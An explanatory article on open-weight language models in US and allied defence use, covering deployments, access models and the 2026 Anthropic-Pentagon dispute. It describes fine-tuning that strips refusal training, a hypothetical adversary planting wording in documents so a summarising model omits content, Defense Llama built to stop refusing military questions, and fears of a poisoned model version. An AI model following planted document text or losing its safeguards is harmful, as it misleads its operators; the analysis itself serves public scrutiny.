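# Open-weight AI models in government and defence: adoption, security risks and public scrutiny

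## What open-weight models are and why defence use raises special questions

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone can download, run and change such a model. Most of the models discussed here are language models, which write and summarise text, answer questions and produce software. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private, so customers can use the model only as a service or under contract.

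Armed forces, civilian agencies and their contractors use open-weight models largely because a downloaded model can run on a network without internet access and no vendor can withdraw it. But rivals and criminals can download the same files. The technology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both protection and harm. For instance, a model that finds software flaws helps engineers patch them and intruders exploit them.

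### Weights, and what it takes to run a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens and gives each one a number. The model uses its weights to calculate from these numbers a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

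Weights are useless without the other components needed to run the model, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for releases that include the complete weights, the tokenizer, a description of the architecture (the layout of the calculations) and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone who has all of these can read the full list of probabilities for the next token at each step, whereas a customer of a closed chat service sees only the finished text, which may have passed through filters or a second model.

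OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, a common precision, these weights would fill about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored most of them at 4.25 bits, a kind of rounding called quantisation, which reduced the file to about 65 gigabytes. That fits in the memory of a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The smaller model can run in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took far more computing, 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on one chip. Anyone who downloads the weights can use the trained model without repeating that work, and pays only for the hardware to run it.

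Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, to change its behaviour or add skills. An engineer gives the model an input and the answer it should produce, measures how unlikely the model is to give that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more likely. Many such steps produce a new set of weights. The published model is called the base model, and the altered one is a derivative. Because access to the weights makes such changes possible, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats weights as a particularly important component for governance.

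The same procedure can remove protections. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but the effects of that training are stored in the weights, so further training can undo them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. A closed service also has filters and monitoring around the model, which are not included in an open-weight download. OpenAI warns developers who build on gpt-oss that in some settings they will have to add such protections themselves.

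Distillation is another way of making one model from another, and it requires only the first model's outputs. A developer collects that model's answers to many questions and trains a second model on them, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities. Closed models can be distilled too, and OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post of 30 September 2026 on disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. The vendor of a closed service has a chance of noticing distillation because every question passes through its servers, whereas someone who distils an open-weight model can generate all the answers in private.

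### Who controls a model under each form of access

Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models with freely available weights, data and code. Their scale doesn't include closed models run on the customer's own servers, an arrangement that matters a good deal in defence. The table below adds it and merges some of the other levels.

| Form of access | Who can inspect the model | Who can change it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
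|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer; customers can only test its answers | The developer; customers only through a fine-tuning service, if there is one | The developer or its cloud host | The developer |
| Closed model on the customer's servers | The developer; the customer can test its answers | The developer, with the customer's consent | The customer | The customer, though the developer can withhold new versions |
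| Open weights | Anyone, apart from data and code that the developer keeps | Anyone | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody; users can only delete their own copies |
| Fully open model | Anyone, including its training data and code | Anyone | Whoever runs each copy | Nobody; users can only delete their own copies |

The arrangement in the second row is already in use. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network, was running OpenAI's closed o3 model. According to an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

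A 2026 court case raised the question of how much control a vendor keeps after such a delivery. The US Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" for them once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them beforehand, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). According to another filing, described in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic's staff cannot log in to a military system to alter a model, cannot read users' prompts, and can supply an update only if both the government and its cloud provider approve. Anthropic has reason to play down its control when fighting such an accusation, but its account is consistent with the use of a closed-off network, since the vendor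 has no connection to it.

If Anthropic is right, two benefits often credited to open weights, privacy from the vendor and protection from a sudden shut-off, come mostly from where the model runs. Published weights also give users the freedom to alter the model without permission and a supply that does not depend on the next contract. The vendor of a closed model can always decline to deliver the next version or attach conditions, as Anthropic did when its usage policy ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

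If an agency rents an open-weight model as a service from a cloud company, the company may be able to log the agency's requests.

Inspecting a model's weights reveals less than inspecting the source code of ordinary software, which a programmer can read line by line. Weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and researchers learn about them mostly by running the model and measuring its output. Techniques for interpreting a model's internal calculations exist, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that they were not in common use and not known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating a model.

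This is one reason to distinguish open-weight models from fully open ones, although both are often called "open source". *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) notes that the term "open-weight" implies nothing about the data, the training code or the licence. Meta's Llama models, for example, have downloadable weights, but Meta published only the code for running them and attached restrictive licence conditions. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "open-washing" to describe developers that enjoy the reputation or legal advantages of openness without releasing what would make a model open source.

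*Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents a Swiss release at the most open end of the range. Its developers published the weights, several intermediate versions saved during training, the training and evaluation code, and every dataset they used. An investigator who suspects that certain documents shaped the model's answers can search the training data for them. This is impossible with gpt-oss, whose model card only outlines its training data. Rerunning the training to confirm the result would still require a large computer.

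### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still get it from someone who saved or reposted it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that if attackers fine-tune the models to do harm, the company cannot add protections afterwards or revoke access.

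Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. The operator of a closed service can fix a flaw for every customer at once. The publisher of open weights can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch, and anyone who prefers the faulty version, perhaps because it refuses fewer requests, can keep using it. The Apertus developers partly address this by requiring people who download the model to register and accept an acceptable-use policy. The registration lets the developers send them updates, but not people who got the file from someone else.

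A developer therefore has to decide before publication whether it can accept both the model and whatever others may later make from it. It can resolve some of the uncertainty in advance by giving auditors full access or by releasing the weights to progressively larger groups. Permanence appeals to government users, though, because an agency can keep running the same copy it tested months earlier, and the developer cannot withdraw it if the two fall out.

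### Isolated networks and impact levels

Much military work takes place on networks that a commercial chatbot cannot reach. An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to less secure networks. Under a US government definition reproduced by CISA (2020), the federal cybersecurity agency, data cross the gap only by hand and under human control. Administrators must therefore carry every software update across themselves (TechTarget, *air gapping*). The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from DISA, the agency that runs the department's networks, assigns Impact Level 2 to public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 to sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 (IL6), its highest, to data classified up to secret. Users reach a Level 6 service through SIPRNet, the military's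 secret-level network, or through other approved circuits, and the provider must keep its entire infrastructure separate from what it runs for other customers. Impact Level 7 (IL7) is a looser label. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used it in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, its May 2026 announcement of deals with eight companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

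### One file on a secret network

Even in modest cases, open weights raise three questions for a government: what an agency gains by using them, what the same openness gives adversaries, and how much outsiders can check.

Suppose an intelligence unit wants to run a model on a secret network, cut off from the internet, to summarise reports. An engineer downloads the larger gpt-oss model from the internet, checks the file, carries it on a disk to the secret network and loads it onto a server with one suitable GPU. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a civilian system on a similar scale, which finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and passes them to a model to compose an answer. It runs on a single machine with about 48 gigabytes of GPU memory. To stay within that limit, its designers capped the combined length of the model's instructions,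 the passages and the user's question at 10,000 tokens at a time. The intelligence unit might face a similar limit, and would then have to feed in a long report in pieces.

The unit gets summaries without any report leaving the network. It can fine-tune the model on its own abbreviations and formats, and nothing OpenAI does later will change how the model behaves. But the unit also has to do work that a vendor might otherwise do, such as testing the model, filtering its output and installing newer versions.

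A foreign intelligence service can download the same file and experiment on it for months. It might find wording that makes the model omit a paragraph from its summary, then plant that wording in documents it expects the unit to collect. The air gap would not prevent this, because the unit brings the documents in. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including vulnerability to adversarial attacks. The foreign service would first have to guess which model the unit had chosen, and an attack that worked on the base model might fail after the unit's fine-tuning. The service could also use the model to summarise its own intercepts. The relevant harm would then be the marginal risk, meaning whatever the release adds to what the service could already do by other means.

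A university laboratory or the staff of a legislative committee can also download the file and measure how often the base model omits or misstates a fact. But the unit runs a derivative of that model, under its own instructions, on reports that outsiders are not allowed to read, so the error rate they measure may differ noticeably from the unit's. They also need to know which base model to test, and if the unit publishes the name, the foreign service will learn it too.

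## Where governments and armed forces use open-weight models

Some military units already do roughly what the imagined intelligence unit does. By August 2025 the US Army had a chatbot with 75,000 users that ran downloaded models on both its unclassified and its secret network. Few other cases are as well documented. Much of the public record comes from vendors, which often announce a model long before military personnel can use it.

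This section therefore grades the evidence for each use. A use is "announced" when a supplier or agency has stated a plan or offered a model, and "contracted" when the two have signed an agreement. It is "installed" once the model runs where the user needs it, even if only in a test, and "operational" once staff do their ordinary work with it. The grade applies to a particular model, because a platform may offer a dozen models, and heavy use of the platform doesn't prove that anyone picks the open-weight ones. The source also matters, since an engineer who runs a system for the Army is a better witness to its use than the company that sold it.

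### Meta lifts its ban on military use

Meta prohibited military uses in Llama's terms of service until November 2024 (The Intercept, 2024). On 4 November, Clegg (2024), the company's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that US agencies and their contractors could use Llama for defence and national security.

Anyone could already download Llama's weights, so the new policy changed what users were allowed to do with them. Permission matters to contractors, who risk legal trouble and damage to their reputation if they break the terms, but it seems to have mattered less to some other users. Researchers linked to the PLA, China's armed forces, had already adapted Llama, according to reports that autumn.

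Clegg named 14 partner companies and gave a few examples of their work. Oracle was building a tool to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin had added Llama to its internal AI platform for writing code and analysing data. Amazon and Microsoft were hosting the models on their secure government clouds, and IBM offered to run them in data centres that agencies manage themselves. Lockheed's own staff were using Llama, but most of the other uses were still in preparation.

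Meta gave a fuller list in September 2025. Its most substantial case is SOFChat, a chatbot that the start-up Legion Intelligence built with US Special Operations Command for use across the command. According to Meta (2025), special operations forces using SOFChat write intelligence reports 18 times faster and process video nine times faster. If Meta's account is right, SOFChat is in operational use, but the speed figures are a supplier's advertising, and Meta didn't explain what was timed or how many errors the faster reports contained.

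The other examples on the list are more modest. Engineers at Skunk Works, Lockheed's advanced projects division, used a Llama-based assistant to learn the rules of a government flight simulation system and write code to work with it. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) describes a pilot project that the Army's Combined Arms Support Command was running with Meta to speed up equipment repairs using AI and augmented reality.

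### Defense Llama

Scale AI, which supplies training data and software to the military, unveiled Defense Llama on the day Meta changed its policy. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale AI had spent about a year adapting Llama 3 to build it, so the work began before Meta publicly allowed it. Meta was a partner in the project.

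Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, told DefenseScoop that the company had altered the model because officials with approved access to language models on classified networks kept running into refusals. The refusals occurred because developers train commercial models not to discuss warfare with the general public. Tadross described an officer in an exercise who asks for a plan, is advised to seek a diplomatic solution and slams the laptop shut.

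As a remedy, Scale first fine-tuned Llama 3 on material that included military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people show which answers they prefer and the developer adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. The preferred answers followed the intelligence community's style guides because, in Tadross's view, officers have little confidence in chatty answers. The developer of a closed model would have had to make these changes itself or consent to them.

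In a demonstration, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and to another commercial model. One question was which munition to use against a hardened structure near a civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the hardness of the target, its distance from civilians and the time available, while the other model returned an apology and a refusal. The outcome was the same for a question about Iran's tactics against coalition forces.

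The demonstration showed that Scale had reduced refusals, but not that the answers were good. The Intercept soon reported criticism of an answer pictured on Scale's website, in which Defense Llama recommended guided bombs that an F-35B could drop on a reinforced concrete building while limiting collateral damage. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found that the answer misidentified a warhead and referred to a 500-pound penetrating bomb that the United States doesn't have. He also considered advice worthless when the only known fact about the building was that it was concrete. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, said the errors would be more dangerous if the analyst had no munitions training and so was less likely to notice them.

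Scale replied that the image was a hypothetical example, not output from the deployed model, and later captioned it "for demo purposes only". This fairly answers the specific criticism, because the experts had judged an advertisement and had no access to the product. But it also means that no public evidence supports Scale's own claim of accuracy.

It is also unclear how widely the military used Defense Llama. Tadross said some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber, could already use it on certain networks, but declined to identify the networks or the units. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept that no US targeting cell was choosing weapons with such a model. Both statements could be true, since a headquarters could use a chatbot for other work. Scale didn't answer when The Intercept asked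 whether customers used the product the way the advertisement showed.

Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) offered the model for integration into command-and-control systems, but the offer is not evidence that any such system contains it.

### A model on the space station

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with a large defence business, worked with Meta to put a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 on the International Space Station. The system, called Space Llama, was meant to find information in technical documents and instructions without an internet connection. The partners hoped it would replace paper documents on board and make the crew less reliant on instructions from the ground, according to Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025).

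HPE, whose computer on the space station ran Space Llama, dates the run to April 2025. Reim reported in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* that a test on 24 April found the system "fully functional". The companies rated it at level 8 on the space industry's nine-level scale of technological maturity. Level 8 means that a system has passed its tests, and level 9 means that it has proved itself in an actual mission.

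Booz Allen paid for the project as internal research and development, according to Space Insider's *Booz Allen, Meta Pack AI-Powered ‘Space Llama’ For Space Station Repairs*. The station's laboratory is civilian, so the test matters to defence mainly because it showed that a small model can work far from any data centre.

### The chatbots that the services built themselves

The strongest evidence of operational use comes from the services' own technical staff. The Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began developing CamoGPT, an Army chatbot with 75,000 users, in autumn 2023 and first deployed it the following spring. "We simply host published, open-source models," Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, told Comanse (2025) in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, naming Meta, Google and the French company Mistral as developers. The team had about eight people, most of them contractors, which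 was too few to train a competitive language model but enough to download several and build a chat service around them.

CamoGPT can process both unclassified data and classified data on the secret-level SIPRNet. Comanse gives a total of 75,000 users but doesn't break it down by network or model. The article describes the system as a prototype without internet access. Doyle's team hoped eventually to have an Army-specific model that would handle Army acronyms and doctrine better.

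The Air Force Research Laboratory introduced NIPRGPT on the unclassified military network in June 2024. The laboratory ran open-source models on its own servers and did not train them further. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, NIPRGPT gained 80,000 users in three months and 700,000 before it closed in December 2025.

NIPRGPT began as an experiment but had full authorisation by 2025. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms that staff could use NIPRGPT for operational purposes with sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5). A certified Pentagon "red team", which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had tested the infrastructure and the models. The department also stated that NIPRGPT had never loaded models from a "nation state actor", but didn't list the models it had loaded.

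The Army nevertheless blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, described the block as part of a move from experiments to properly governed use. One service's approval of a system does not bind another, even within the same department.

A month later the Army introduced a second system of its own, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which it rents from Ask Sage under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) lists closed models from OpenAI and Google alongside Mistral, "several open-source LLMs" and "LLM3A.3.3", which is probably Llama 3.3. The Army used the Workspace to draft the announcement, which may explain the garbled name.

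According to the announcement, the Workspace updated 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week. The Army estimated that people would have needed 50,000 hours, at ten minutes per description. This is operational use of the platform, but the Army didn't say which model the Workspace used, and it could have been a closed one. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of Defense Department teams use Ask Sage, but that figure doesn't show which models they use either. The Army also planned to extend the Workspace to SIPRNet and more highly classified networks by the end of May 2025.

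### OpenAI's gpt-oss as a base for military products

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, gave contractors an American alternative to Llama, and the smaller one fits on a laptop. In the clearest military example, the start-up EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. Carahsoft, which resells technology to government, offers the resulting model to public-sector customers for use on air-gapped networks.

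The product is on sale, but no military unit has been named as using it. For an open-weight model, however, a short list of known customers is weak evidence of low use. A contractor can build on gpt-oss without telling OpenAI, and an agency that downloads it has no supplier eager to publicise its use. EdgeRunner had previously built a laptop assistant on Llama, and it did not have to negotiate again with Meta or OpenAI to change its base model. Defence products may therefore switch from one open-weight model to another with little public record.

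OpenAI's best-documented military service uses a closed model. It is a version of ChatGPT for a department-wide platform that has drawn far more users than any of the systems above.

### GenAI.mil and the return to closed models

The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first product. By July 2026 the platform had 1.7 million users out of a potential three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and the Grok model joined Gemini on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are closed models, and the department has authorised them for Impact Level 5.

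These figures count the people who have used the platform, and are a poor measure of how much work they do with it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official describes using GenAI.mil for everything possible and refusing to look at work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another says that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription, and complains of being unable to use GenAI.mil to build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks in several steps. The platform's managers count more than 100,000 custom agents, so either access varies between users or people mean different things by "agent".

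GenAI.mil displaced some of the older platforms. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT to make way for it, and the Marine Corps began to move away from its earlier tools. DefenseScoop found that the Army was still offering both CamoGPT and the Workspace after the launch, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's description of GenAI.mil as the only approved AI platform seems too strong. On unclassified networks, at least, hundreds of thousands of Air Force users lost a service that had begun with open-weight models and were directed to one whose known models are all closed.

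### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with companies to put their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks, IL6 and IL7. The final list had eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department described them all as frontier AI companies, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computing infrastructure, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX were included chiefly for their closed models.

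Nvidia and Reflection are the two companies that bring open-weight models. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron family of models, which it designed for agents, according to TechSpot. Reflection, a start-up founded in 2024 by former Google DeepMind researchers and later backed by Nvidia, had not released any model at the time.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, called open source "a new effort here at the department" in a television interview that Breaking Defense quoted. A department-wide agreement made directly with the developers of open models was new, but such models were already in use. The Army had CamoGPT on SIPRNet the previous summer, and Scale had claimed classified users for Defense Llama in 2024. Michael presented the agreements as a way to have several suppliers, after a dispute with Anthropic had shown the danger of relying on one.

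The eight agreements were at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were on contract while others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose installation dates or payments. A Reflection spokeswoman called the company's arrangement a "shared understanding" and a first step, which suggests it was not a purchase.

Nvidia cannot stop the Pentagon from copying Nemotron's published weights, but an agreement can bring engineers, support and a route through security approval, which do not come with the download. The department controls what enters its classified networks, and its announcement commits the companies to provide resources for deployment there.

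### What has reached classified networks since

Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026, five months after the Pentagon's announcement. The company reported benchmark scores similar to those of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in July (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*), though a newer version of GLM had come out in August. By 16 October, Reflection had published Beam's weights and recipes for the later stages of training (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The Pentagon could have received a copy earlier in private, but it had no public Reflection model to install until October.

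The best evidence about the classified networks dates from September, when Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. Users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting work, had moved months earlier. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Vincent's article on the move does not mention Nemotron or Reflection.

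In July, a report by Edwards cited a Defense One article as saying that GenAI.mil already hosted products from Nvidia and six of the other companies at IL6 and IL7. But in the same report, an official looks forward to taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, and ChatGPT is described as arriving on the platform later. The report probably conflates the May agreements with what the platform actually hosts. This evidence shows agreements for the classified use of Nemotron and Beam, but doesn't prove that either has been installed.

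Slow progress would not be surprising. The department announced on 9 February that it was adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, but staff could not log in to it until nearly seven months later, on an unclassified network. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said at the end of June that ordinary security authorisation can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date.

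### Palantir and Nemotron on air-gapped networks

Palantir offers another way to run Nemotron on closed networks. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the company's product, introduced at the end of June 2026, as an engine for running open models in environments that the customer controls. Under the plan in NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, Palantir will adapt Nemotron to an agency's work, and the agency will run the adapted model on its own air-gapped hardware, train it further on its own data and keep ownership of the new weights. Palantir's software will control which data the model may use and keep records for audit.

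The most distinctive part of this arrangement is the promise of ownership. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own files creates weights that encode some of their contents, and it could keep those weights if it later left Palantir. It might still depend on Palantir for the surrounding software.

Nvidia announced what Palantir "will" do but named no agency as a customer. Its examples of government work, such as food safety and motorway infrastructure, are civilian. Neither company has shown a Nemotron model running on a military air-gapped network.

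The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories as well as civilian research, is another prospective customer for open models. In May 2026 it agreed to a partnership under which Reflection would supply its own models, according to Forlini.

### Allied governments

In late 2024, Meta extended its permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. Meta was deciding which allies could use its model for defence, although it cannot control who downloads it.

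The announcement is evidence only that these governments had access to Llama. It named suppliers that could provide the model, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Ask Sage, but no allied unit that was using it.

France has an agreement with Mistral for its armed forces, which is a stronger commitment than Meta's general permission. However, Mistral sells closed models as well as publishing open ones, so the agreement alone does not show that French forces use open-weight models. There is clearer evidence that the US Army uses Mistral's open models, because Doyle specified that CamoGPT hosts published models.

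Reflection has taken part in a government-supported project to develop models for the South Korean market, according to TechSpot. The project is industrial policy, and TechSpot reported no military role for the models.

### The cases compared

The table gives each case the highest grade that the evidence supports, and notes where that grade is based on a supplier's claims. It includes GenAI.mil for comparison.

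| User | Model | Purpose | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Army, CamoGPT | Published models from Meta, Google and Mistral | General chatbot on unclassified and secret networks | Operational, though still a prototype in August 2025 |
| US Air Force, NIPRGPT | Open-source models, not named | General chatbot for unclassified work | Operational until it closed in December 2025 |
| US Army, Enterprise LLM Workspace | Mistral, probably Llama 3.3 and other open models, beside closed ones | Drafting and personnel records | Platform operational; use of the open models not shown |
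| US Special Operations Command, SOFChat | Llama | Intelligence reports and video analysis | Operational, on Meta's word |
| Unnamed users in combatant commands | Defense Llama | Planning and intelligence | Operational, on Scale's word |
| International Space Station laboratory | Space Llama, based on Llama 3.2 | Searching technical documents offline | Installed and tested in April 2025 |
| Army Combined Arms Support Command | Llama | Faster equipment repairs | Pilot project announced |
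| Public-sector customers, none named | EdgeRunner's model, based on gpt-oss-20b | Military assistant for isolated networks | Announced and on sale |
| Defense Department, IL6 and IL7 | Nvidia Nemotron | Agents | Agreement announced; contract status not public |
| Defense Department, IL6 and IL7 | Reflection's models; Beam published in October 2026 | Not specified | Announced as a "shared understanding" |
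| US agencies through Palantir, none named | Customised Nemotron | Government work on air-gapped networks | Announced |
| Nine allied countries, NATO and EU institutions | Llama | Defence and national security | Access announced |
| French armed forces | Mistral models, not specified | Not specified | Contracted; open weights not established |
| Defense Department, GenAI.mil | Gemini, ChatGPT Mil and Grok, all closed | Unclassified office work | Operational |

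## Deciding between open weights and a closed service

An agency that wants a language model can download an open-weight model or pay a vendor for access to a closed one. Sometimes a single requirement decides the choice. For example, a submarine crew with no connection cannot use a cloud service. Otherwise the agency has to weigh capability, control, privacy, cost and support, and decide who will be responsible when the model makes an error. It can also use both kinds for different tasks, as the US Army does in its Enterprise LLM Workspace.

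### How far behind open models are

The best closed models are more capable than the best open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. For each open model, Raschka took its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on a common scale, and looked for the first publicly available closed model to score as high.

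On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

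These averages obscure differences between benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers of open models tune them to the public tests. If so, an agency's own unpublished work would be more like the private tests. Rankings also depend on the index used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports an Artificial Analysis score that put Kimi two points above Claude Fable 5.1, whereas Raschka's comparison puts the two level.

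An average also cannot show how a model performs in a particular field, such as cyber operations, or whether it refuses questions about munitions. The agency may not be able to use the leading open model. If a US military unit cannot use a Chinese model, Ergo's six-month gap is the relevant one, and Ergo's weights have been public only since 1 December.

Whether open models' lag of a few months matters depends on the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models can do tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months sooner. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but the newsletter Interconnects also finds that closed models keep making new tasks possible and open ones later make them cheap. An agency that summarises reports gains little from the newest model,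 whereas one that wants AI agents to work unsupervised for a day may gain a lot. Security approval can also take longer than the lag. The Pentagon's AI chief says the ordinary process can take up to two years, so an open model approved quickly could be better than the closed model available on the same network.

### The uses that Anthropic would not allow

A more capable model doesn't help an agency if the vendor forbids the task the agency needs it for. Anthropic and the Defense Department had a dispute over such restrictions in 2026, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail.

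US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

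In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made similar wording compulsory in the department's AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he was concerned that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

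The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that Anthropic had proposed requiring officials to call the company in real time to request an exception. If his account is accurate, this requirement would have been a serious handicap in combat. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to it. An analysis in Lawfare, a national security publication, criticised the department's eventual response but accepted that Claude raised real concerns about vendor reliability.

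On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

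Congress created the supply-chain risk label to keep out suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth formally applied it to Anthropic in early March under two laws. The law firm Mayer Brown pointed out in its guide for contractors, *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), that neither law covers a contractor's commercial work unrelated to its government contracts, so Hegseth's public statement went beyond his legal powers.

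### Two courts disagree

Disputes under the two laws go to different courts, and Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. In California, the district court suspended the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the department had changed its argument. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could do neither, the department's lawyers argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

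The judge concluded that the department had violated the First Amendment because its real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge also found that the department had failed to give Anthropic proper notice and that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors' unrelated business with the company. The ruling leaves the department free to choose another vendor.

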